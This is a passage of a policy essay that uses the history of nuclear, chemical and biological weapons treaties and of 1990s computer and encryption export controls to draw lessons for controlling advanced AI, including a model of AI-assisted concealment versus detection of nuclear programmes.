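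Kemp concluded that governments should worry less about access to technology and more about why countries want nuclear weapons. That means reducing the threats those countries face and making the weapons a source of shame instead of status. He wanted to keep supply-side controls because he thought they still limited the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb, and hindered badly run programmes.

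Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agreed and credited the NPT with much of the restraint. He said that only nine members were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and that all but Iraq and Syria had stopped well short of a weapon. That is too generous, since North Korea cheated as a member and tested a bomb in 2006, after announcing its withdrawal. Still, nine known or suspected cheats among roughly 190 members is a very good record.

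Others think Kemp underrated supply-side controls. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and had to buy technology abroad, often illicitly. If so, export controls were aimed at the right countries, even if Sweden or Italy could have built centrifuges without imports.

Montgomery goes further and argues that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed proliferation. His example is Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, in the 1970s and whose network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan dropped a simpler design to pursue this one. Kemp estimates that the Pakistani machine took six years to complete, while simple home-grown ones took two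 on average. Iran and Libya inherited the same problems. Because Khan's customers needed the same parts, intelligence agencies could also track their orders.

Kemp and Montgomery mostly answer different questions, since Kemp describes what a competent state could do and Montgomery describes what the states that wanted a shortcut actually did. The countries best able to build centrifuges mostly had little reason to build bombs. Several of those with a strong reason had weak industries, so they bought parts from abroad, which exposed them to export controls and spies. This mismatch between ability and motive was partly luck. North Korea chose a better design and was soon making the parts itself, probably by 2009, so it was much harder to stop.

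AI could weaken the part of this record that favours controls. If AI models helped governments manage research programmes and diagnose mistakes, fewer programmes would fail through incompetence, and fewer governments would need someone like Khan. Montgomery doubts that AI will have much net effect, because countries still have to absorb a new technology and other countries react when they try. But his argument relies heavily on tacit knowledge being hard to acquire, so it will get weaker if AI becomes good at teaching practical skills.

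### How long repairs took

The regime has had serious failures, and governments usually strengthened it afterwards.

| Failure | Main repair | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, published January 1978 | 3 years 8 months |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Model Additional Protocol, May 1997 | About 6 years |
| Khan network's sales, from about 1987 | Proliferation Security Initiative, May 2003; Resolution 1540, April 2004 | 16 to 17 years from the first sales |

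India made the plutonium for its nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and agreed on common conditions for sales. These meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual rules, so India can now buy civilian nuclear technology while keeping its weapons.

Iraq was an NPT member under regular inspection, but inspectors went to the sites it declared, and much of the weapons work was elsewhere. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and access to more places, including some that a country has not declared as nuclear sites. It applies only where a government accepts it. More than 140 governments have accepted it, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

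The Khan network shows why the starting date matters when measuring how quickly governments stop proliferation. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, according to Montgomery, but let the network run while they learned more about it. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted while it was carrying centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its programme two months later.

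The United States had already launched the Proliferation Security Initiative that May. Its members agree to stop suspicious cargoes using their existing legal powers. The immediate prompt came in December 2002, when Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen and had to let it go because no law forbade the shipment. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to ban non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control related materials. It binds even countries that never joined the treaties, and is the closest existing law to a global rule against such weapons in private hands. But each government decides how to carry it out, and many have done so only in part.

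Allison and Herzog note that improvements in detection have also tended to follow crises. Waiting for a crisis was tolerable when centrifuge technology took decades to spread, but it would be much riskier with AI. If the compute needed to match a given model fell sixfold a year, it would fall about 700-fold in the time between India's test and the publication of the guidelines, and more than 46,000-fold in the six years it took to respond to Iraq.

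### Biological and chemical treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and the convention's formal remedy was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The outside world learned much more from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

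Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats. That objection has some force, because a laboratory growing bacteria for vaccines can look much like one growing them for weapons. But outsiders spent more than a decade arguing over whether a large Soviet outbreak was natural, which suggests that even imperfect inspections would have been useful. In December 2022 members set up a working group to revisit compliance and verification, but it had not agreed on a system by late 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI.

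The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of them had been destroyed. This was a major success for disarmament. The convention also allows members to demand short-notice "challenge inspections" of each other, but no member has ever done so.

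Syria is the Chemical Weapons Convention's worst failure. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the convention within weeks, under threat of American strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But its forces kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. OPCW investigators later identified the Syrian air force as responsible for several attacks. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for such attacks.

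In 2014 Kemp cited chemical weapons as a model for shaming governments, arguing that the few dictators who built them became outcasts and eventually lost power. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, ruled for more than eleven years after the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, before rebels overthrew him for reasons that went far beyond sarin. Shame evidently does little to restrain a ruler who is already fighting for survival.

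Inspection clearly made a difference. The OPCW could verify destruction and publish evidence about who had used chemical weapons, whereas nobody could do the same for the Soviet biological programme. But the OPCW could not make other governments punish Syria, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect its ally.

### The nuclear regime in 2026

The NPT's members hold a review conference roughly every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as did those in 2015 and 2022. Members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

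Iran was the main obstacle to agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The final draft said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping language critical of Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. Many other countries wanted the document to mention the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

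Negotiators had weakened the draft before it failed. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that they had removed their concerns about North Korea's programme and a direct call for Russia and the United States to replace New START, the treaty that limited their nuclear arsenals until it expired in February. In November, Khotcholava still saw divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (2026).

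The NPT still binds its members when a review conference fails, and inspections and export controls don't depend on a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional dispute caused the deadlock each time, and thinks review conferences should stop focusing on such disputes. That might help the next conference agree on a document, but it would leave the hardest cases for others to resolve.

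The attacks on Iran may do more lasting damage than the missing document. Governments accept inspections more easily if inspections bring some protection from attack, and they could conclude from Iran's experience that inspections don't. They could also conclude that secret nuclear work invites bombing. Both lessons are plausible, but the second would make governments more willing to accept inspections, not less.

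Deadlock also makes inspections harder to modernise. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* complains that treaty members at a 2025 preparatory meeting again sidelined new verification tools, including AI-based monitoring and sensors that detect antineutrinos, particles that reactors emit.

### Could AI help hiders more than inspectors?

Allison and Herzog use a simple model to ask what happens if AI helps countries hide nuclear programmes and also helps inspectors find them. They give each side a score. P measures the ability to build and hide a weapon, and D measures the ability to detect one. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so inspectors begin 30 points ahead. The probability of detecting a secret programme is

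0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

so there is always at least a 10 per cent chance. This produces something like a cliff. When inspectors are ten points ahead, they detect 98 per cent of programmes. When the scores are equal they detect 55 per cent, and when inspectors are ten points behind they detect only 12 per cent.

P grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120 because companies keep improving general-purpose AI whether or not anyone wants it for weapons. D rises in occasional jumps because governments pay for detection and tend to act after crises. The paper compares two modest upgrades over ten years with a "moonshot" of three larger ones that starts in the first year. It assumes a 5 per cent chance of a new secret attempt each year, from ten technically advanced countries with a 0.5 per cent chance each. In another version, the rate can rise up to fourfold once hiding becomes much easier.

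The table gives the resulting probability of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years.

| Initial doubling time of P | Modest upgrades | Moonshot | Modest upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the model, better detection works very well if AI improves slowly and hardly at all if it improves quickly, unless easier hiding also tempts more countries to try. In the fastest scenario, P overtakes D after about 13 months, and the moonshot delays that by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI improves that quickly, governments would gain more from controlling AI, or from reducing countries' desire for the bomb, than from better detectors.

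The numbers are invented, and the paper presents the model as a way of organising the problem, not a forecast. At least one of its claims looks wrong. The paper claims that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its own formula gives a reduction of only about 6 per cent. The general point about timing still holds, since an upgrade that arrives after the cliff helps little.

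A bigger doubt is whether the ability to hide a nuclear programme can double every seven months. That pace comes from measures of AI progress, and better AI does not remove the need for uranium, buildings and power. Montgomery observes that a hall of 3D-printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as a hall of ordinary ones. Allison and Herzog include their ceiling for this reason, but its level, more than twice the inspectors' starting score, is a guess. The slower scenarios seem more believable for nuclear weapons.

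### What carries over to AI

The nuclear regime survived the centrifuge largely because most governments that could have built a bomb decided not to. Kemp's advice to work on motives makes sense when fewer than 200 governments are involved and each has territory, trade and allies to lose, but it offers much less protection against individuals. Allison and Herzog assume one attempt every twenty years. If a million people had access to a weapon, keeping attempts that rare would require each of them to have no more than a one-in-20-million chance of making an attempt in a given year, which diplomacy cannot achieve.

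Centrifuges also stopped getting cheaper while a plant still cost about $20 million, a price that almost any state can afford but nearly all individuals cannot. The plant's owner needs uranium as well. Open-weight AI models have no comparable price floor. Controls on them are therefore less like safeguards on uranium than like the 1960 centrifuge secrecy agreement, which could protect only the newest advances. Controls on DNA synthesis and precursor chemicals are closer to uranium safeguards.

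The Khan network suggests that suppliers can help investigators even when their controls don't stop every buyer. Someone who needs outside help has to reveal a little of what they are doing, and investigators can follow one customer to others. The same is true of customers of DNA suppliers and of companies that keep their models on their own servers, but not of people who run open-weight models.

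AI development is harder to inspect than uranium enrichment. In some ways it resembles biology, because the same equipment serves harmless and dangerous purposes. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the danger of a treaty that relies on promises alone. Even when inspectors establish the facts, governments may do very little about them, as in Syria.

An AI agreement would also need a faster way to change its rules. Allison and Herzog recommend standing technical bodies with the power to revise verification methods as technology changes. The NPT's members have not agreed on a review document since 2010, so a treaty that needed unanimous consent for every update could be obsolete before its members agreed on the first one.

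## What happened when computers and encryption became cheap?

Unlike centrifuges, computers kept getting cheaper. Throughout the 1990s, American officials tried, and largely failed, both to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons designers and to stop the spread abroad of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

### CoCom and the supercomputer

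In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. Until the mid-1980s they restricted nearly every computer.

CoCom has a good reputation. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that it worked, and *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) found few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. But Soviet weakness in computing made CoCom's task easier. The most powerful computer that Soviet factories produced in series, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, had a peak speed of 94 million calculations a second, while the American Cray-1 had reached 160 million in 1976.

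Personal computers were much harder to control because manufacturers around the world made millions of them and sold them through so many dealers that nobody could track where they went. In January 1985 the United States stopped trying to control the early models and concentrated on high-end machines. Japan had become the other main supplier of those, so the two governments had agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. They first used a list of about ten named computers, then replaced it with a performance threshold in 1991.

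CoCom dissolved in 1994, partly because its members could no longer agree which countries to restrict. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each government makes its own licensing decisions, so one member may sell what another has refused to.

### A threshold that doubled every year

The threshold was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. As the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) explains, an exporter calculated each processor's maximum speed, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the processor handled, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine. This gave officials a single number to regulate by, but it measured only the hardware's theoretical peak, so two machines with the same score could perform quite differently on a real task.

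From January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The threshold mattered most for the third tier, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan. The table mainly follows *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Its first two figures defined a supercomputer for most destinations, and the rest applied to the third tier.

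| Date set or announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | What widely sold machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | By early 1993 some workstations exceeded the limit |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | By 1995 a one-processor workstation matched a one-processor Cray of the late 1980s |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military | Multiprocessor machines had reached 4,000 to 5,000 by mid-1995 |
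| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Linked groups of ordinary computers had reached about 70,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | No comparable figure |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | The fastest mass-market chip scored 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Eight-processor machines scoring 26,000 were due early in the year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A popular 32-processor server scored 190,000 |

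The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004 a new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the 1992 definition of a supercomputer. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a new measure, weighted teraflops, which counts trillions of calculations a second on long numbers. Critics had complained that such a change would only replace one measure of speed with another.

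Officials mostly based each threshold on what companies were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected a machine scoring 26,000 to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. This kept the rule from interfering with the industry, but the limit had little to do with what a weapons designer needed.

### The lower limit of controllability

The US Commerce and Defense Departments had sponsored the 1995 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart to put the thresholds on a firmer footing. According to Goodman and colleagues, controls on powerful computers make sense only if three premises hold:

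1. Some important military problems really do require a powerful computer.
2. Some country of concern has the scientific and military skill to work on those problems.
3. The computers have features that allow governments to control them.

If either of the first two is false, there is no reason to have the controls. If the third is false, the controls cannot work.

The third premise leads to what the study calls the lower bound of controllability. This is the performance of the best machine that a country of concern can get regardless of the rules, by building it or by buying one that sells too widely to track. A threshold below that level burdens honest sellers and stops hardly anyone. Small, cheap computers are hard to control because customers can buy them from independent dealers and upgrade them themselves. Large vector supercomputers were much easier to control because the manufacturer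 usually sold them directly and helped install them. The study assumed that a popular model would be beyond control within about two years of going on sale.

Military uses set the upper bound. The researchers asked engineers for the least powerful computer on which they could usefully do each job, and recommended a threshold between the lower bound and the first important group of uses above it. In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of uses, in weapons research, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, in military operations such as defending ships against missiles, began at about 10,000. The government set the threshold at 7,000 for civilian buyers in the third tier.

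The study expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, so even well-chosen thresholds would soon be too low to enforce.

The computing power needed for a given task also tends to fall as software improves. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, a score mass-market chips had exceeded by 2000. Controls on computing power therefore eventually fail for any fixed task, and they serve a purpose only while new, more demanding tasks keep appearing. Fixed-capability targets for AI have the same problem, which Goodman and colleagues described thirty years ago.

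Controls on computers may have done little to stop new countries from building nuclear weapons, though they could slow established nuclear powers. Scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. A 1998 Energy Department study concluded that a new nuclear state could probably build only simple weapons, for which a personal computer was good enough. The study concluded that powerful computers would help China most, by letting it improve its existing weapons without testing them.

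### The auditors' objections

In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress, criticised the case for the 1996 increase. GAO objected that Goodman and colleagues had offered no hard evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had never estimated what control would cost. They had suggested that a model might become hard to track anywhere from 200 units to several thousand. Nor had they assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers, because the government did not collect the necessary data.

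Officials raised the thresholds anyway, without doing their own threat assessment. They could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to their own study, it was already impossible to control exports of machines twice as powerful.

GAO also found that Russia and China could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions, because American companies dominated the world market and Japan, home of their main competitors, had similar controls. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated idea in a global market. GAO and Goodman and colleagues disagreed partly because GAO considered whether a buyer could find another supplier, while Goodman and colleagues also considered whether anyone could track thousands of American machines after dealers had resold them. The study's evidence was thin, as GAO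 said, but it correctly predicted where the technology was heading.

The 1996 rules also made exporters responsible for judging whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was especially hard in China. The government approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. American officials could visit a buyer to check that a computer was still there, but they could not easily tell what it was doing. China did not agree to such visits until 1998, and by January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections.

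Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. It also made the president wait six months before raising that level. If computing power doubles every year, machines become about 40 per cent more powerful in that time.

### Clusters

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share the work on one problem. *Building on the Basics* gave clusters little weight, although it called for more research on them. By May 1999, engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold the government set in August 2000. A buyer could therefore exceed the limit using only machines that needed no licence.

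GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concludes that the system was ineffective for this reason. It quotes a warning from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". The White House report that justified the new threshold discussed clusters but did not mention that clusters already exceeded that threshold. It also covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses at or below the new level.

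Clusters were imperfect substitutes for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically. The controls may therefore still have delayed a weapons programme somewhat and added to its work. In their follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer judged the controls still viable but much weaker than before.

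Controls can also create new suppliers. India's weather bureau installed a Cray supercomputer in 1986, under safeguards so strict that the country's scientists could not use it. Indian institutes then built their own machines from chips that anyone could buy, and in 1992 they unveiled a supercomputer called the Param. Within a few years there were more than thirty Params in India and abroad, including in Russia. They gave India some independence, though they were still well behind American machines.

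### How encryption escaped

Until the 1970s, governments had encryption largely to themselves because serious work on it required expensive equipment. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000 (roughly $1 million in today's money) for each machine it used to break the German Enigma cipher. Decades later, testing a new cipher still took a mainframe computer that cost millions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and protects communications for the US government, therefore had few outsiders to worry about.

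Then university researchers began to publish work on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. A year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented RSA, a practical way to do this. British government cryptographers had already discovered the same ideas, but keeping them secret delayed everyone else by only a few years.

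American law treated encryption as a munition for export, though people could use it freely at home. The export rules hardly mattered while personal computers were too slow to run RSA encryption comfortably, but by the early 1990s they were fast enough. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Supporters printed PGP's source code as a book, which was legal to export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer.

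In 1991 the National Academies had already advised that laws could not practically control unauthorised flows of technical data over networks, and they recommended lifting export controls on software sold over the counter.

The government also limited the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad. The strength of a cipher depends partly on the length of its key. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries them all but adds very little work for the user. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were limited to about 40 bits, which gives roughly a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days using computers at the institutions where he worked.

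The US government's civilian standard used 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times longer to search than 40-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke it in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At about 90 billion keys a second, the machine could test every 40-bit key in 12 seconds, but would need about 10^20 years to test every 128-bit key.

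Like the MTOPS thresholds, the limit on key length went out of date, and it left legitimate customers abroad poorly protected. American companies complained that foreign competitors could offer stronger encryption. In 1993 the government proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which provided strong encryption but let officials hold copies of the keys. Hardly anyone wanted it. In 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list. In January 2000, about 23 years after the invention of RSA, his administration let companies export mass-market products of any strength to most countries after a single review.

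The old export rules were still weakening security in 2015. Researchers found that year that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak keys once meant for export, because the websites' software still supported them.

### Is AI like encryption?

Felix Choussat thinks AI is more like encryption than like nuclear weapons. AI and encryption are both software with military value, expensive to design and almost free to copy. Both reach more people as computing gets cheaper, and both have a large commercial market and researchers who believe in publishing their work. He concludes that dangerous AI will spread unless governments do a great deal to prevent it.

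Choussat also recognises that the comparison is limited mainly because encryption mostly protects people. When the controls failed, banks, shops and their customers became safer. Criminals benefited too, and ransomware gangs now use encryption to lock their victims' files, but the failure released nothing like a weapon of mass destruction. If code-breaking had improved faster than code-making, the same failure could have exposed bank accounts and state secrets everywhere. The encryption dispute is good evidence that governments struggle to contain useful software, but it provides very little evidence of how much harm would follow if they lost control of software that helped people build weapons.

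The comparison is also too pessimistic in one respect. Diffie and Hellman needed hardly any equipment to invent public-key cryptography, but training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which governments can monitor during training. That advantage mostly disappears once somebody publishes the model's weights.

### Designing rules that last

Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to review the computer thresholds at least once a year. When computing power doubled annually, a threshold could be off by a factor of two by the next yearly review. If the compute needed to match an AI capability falls tenfold a year, the error could reach a factor of ten. An AI threshold would need more frequent reviews or a formula that adjusts it automatically. Regulators would also have to count all the hardware that a buyer controls, because buyers could easily avoid limits on individual machines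 by linking them into clusters.

Officials repeatedly raised the MTOPS limits on computer exports, which pleased exporters and reduced the number of licences. An AI threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability would have to be lowered over time instead, and there is no example in the history of computer or encryption controls of a government tightening a limit for long.

Commercial pressure against controls would be strong. In the 1990s computer companies argued that export sales paid for the research on which American military strength depended, and that foreign rivals would take any business they lost. The argument was serious, but the sums could be modest. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China, about 3 per cent of its worldwide exports of these goods. License applications for computer exports to China came to only $35 million that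 fiscal year, partly because the threshold for requiring a license was by then so high.

Industry did not win every time. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to end the computer controls, but the 1997 law prevented him. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law, so the controls stayed in place, although they were ineffective.

For controls on information, timing matters more than the exact threshold. The United States let anyone in the country have strong encryption but tried to stop its export, which became hopeless once people could send a copy abroad in seconds. A rule on AI models would have to apply before release, while the weights are still on a few companies' servers.

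### Does a concentrated chip supply help?

AI chips look easier to control than the computers of the 1990s. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest details on the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Both would be hard to replace, so countries that want to build their own AI chips face a much bigger obstacle than the Indian engineers who built the Param from parts sold on the open market. The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide because they are enormous and use a lot of electricity.

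However, the supply of powerful computers was fairly concentrated in 1998 too. American companies dominated and Japan had similar controls, but the controls still failed because dealers resold machines and ordinary computers became powerful enough to link together. Even a manufacturer with a monopoly on making chips does not automatically know where they are two years after selling them.

Concentration also delays the spread of a fixed capability for less time than it would have in the 1990s. Suppose a dangerous model takes a million times more computing power to train than an uncontrolled buyer can assemble. If that buyer's computing power doubled every year, as the MTOPS threshold did, and the amount needed stayed the same, the gap would last about twenty years. If the buyer's computing power doubles only every two years but the amount needed falls tenfold each year, the gap lasts about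 five.

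## How can a treaty cover weapons not yet invented?

The American controls on computers and encryption specified a speed or a key length, and the number soon went out of date. A treaty can avoid that problem by defining weapons by their effects. The United Nations has had such a definition since August 1948, when its Commission for Conventional Armaments decided which weapons lay outside its remit. It excluded weapons of mass destruction, which it defined as atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon that had "characteristics comparable in destructive effect".

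Under this wording, nobody needs to know how a future weapon works to classify it. But the commission was only dividing up work between committees, so its definition bans nothing. The definition is also vague about scale. Its list includes both nuclear weapons, one of which killed tens of thousands of people at Hiroshima, and chemical weapons, which may kill a dozen people in an attack, and a future weapon could be "comparable" to either. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for a month might kill many people indirectly, and governments could argue for years about whether it qualified.

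### The Soviet proposal for a general ban

In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against developing or manufacturing any new weapon of mass destruction. The first draft left the weapons to be specified in later negotiations. A revised draft in 1977 gave examples, including infrasound and particle-beam weapons, but neither has since become a weapon of mass destruction.

Western governments objected that nobody could verify a ban on an undefined weapon. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment because they know roughly what an enrichment plant contains. If the banned weapon could use any principle of physics or biology, it could be hidden in almost any advanced laboratory, and no inspection could rule that out. A vague ban would also let each side claim that its rival's next weapon was illegal. Western governments preferred a separate agreement for each new weapon once it had been identified.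 The Soviet Union was secretly violating the Biological Weapons Convention at the time, so they had more reason for suspicion than they knew.

The Western approach also did poorly. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, were an obvious first candidate. In 1979 the two superpowers jointly proposed a ban, but it never became a treaty. In 2023 the General Assembly passed a new resolution against using such weapons by 164 votes to 4, with 13 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia was among the four opposed. There is still no separate treaty on these weapons, although the 1948 definition names them and few governments seem to want them.

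The general ban survives as a resolution. Belarus has sponsored it since 1996, according to the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and it comes back every three years. It now largely reflects the Western position, since it asks the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to watch for new weapons of mass destruction and recommend talks on any it identifies. In the latest vote, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted the resolution with 177 votes in favour. Its 20 co-sponsors included China, Russia and Pakistan. *В ООН принята резолюция Беларуси* (2026), published on 3 November 2026 by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, reports this result but not the number of votes against. In 2017 the vote was 173 to 3, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Belarusian Resolution is adopted by the UN GA First Committee* (2017).

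A government gives up nothing by voting yes. The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) includes both the conference and the First Committee among forums held back by geopolitical gridlock or the need for consensus. If the conference did identify a new weapon, any one member could block action on it.

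### Banning a purpose

The biological and chemical weapons conventions handle definition much better, though only within their own fields. Each contains a general-purpose criterion, which bans items by their hostile purpose instead of by a list. The Biological Weapons Convention covers any biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine, but chlorine that an army puts in a bomb is a chemical weapon.

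Syrian forces used chlorine as a weapon. Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but international investigators could still identify the attacks as uses of chemical weapons. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from a group known as Novichok. The schedules did not mention that group either, but the attack was still illegal.

The weak point of the Chemical Weapons Convention is its exceptions, one of which permits some uses of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than a hundred hostages died. The convention's members did not decide until December 2021 that spraying such drugs into the air is not legitimate law enforcement.

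The criterion is also little help to customs officers, who cannot tell an item's intended purpose by inspecting it. It would work badly for AI models too. Nearly all developers of general models train them for peaceful reasons, so the criterion would apply only to people who later misused a model, and by then anyone might have a copy.

### How long it takes to change a list

Customs officers and suppliers can check goods against a definite list, provided that governments keep it current. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members amend its schedules without renegotiating the treaty. The treaty organisation's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, members have another 90 days to object, and the change takes effect 180 days after approval. The process should take about a year if nobody objects, but adding the Novichok agents took much longer.

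| Event | Date | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Salisbury attack | 4 March 2018 | – |
| United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose additions | October 2018 | 7 months |
| Executive Council recommends them | January 2019 | 10 months |
| Full conference of members approves them, with further additions from Russia | 27 November 2019 | 21 months |
| New schedules take effect | 7 June 2020 | 27 months |

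These were the first chemicals that members had ever added. The delay is even longer if counted from the first warning, in 1992, when a former Soviet chemist spoke publicly about the programme. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new schedules took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the schedules still did not include.

Twenty-seven months is about four to seven times the current lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in hacking. If the compute needed to match a capability fell tenfold each year, it would fall about 180-fold in 27 months.

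Legislators can make a list last longer by naming whole families of items. In 2018 American drug regulators, who had been banning new variants of the opioid fentanyl one by one, temporarily banned the whole family of related substances, including ones that nobody had yet made. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025. Scientists objected that the family also contained harmless substances and perhaps some useful medicines, which is a usual problem with broad entries.

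### Catch-all controls and emerging technologies

Catch-all controls can work very fast when a government knows what it is worried about. Officials can write to an exporter and tell it that certain sales now need a licence, without waiting for the exporter to become suspicious. The United States sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022, when the company's most powerful AI chips were going to China. The requirement applied immediately, and a public rule followed six weeks later.

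A catch-all control depends on having a few large sellers. A letter to Nvidia covered most of the market, but a letter to one of several hundred small suppliers would achieve little. American export rules also generally exempt software that anyone can already download, so a catch-all control would not cover an open-weight model after its release.

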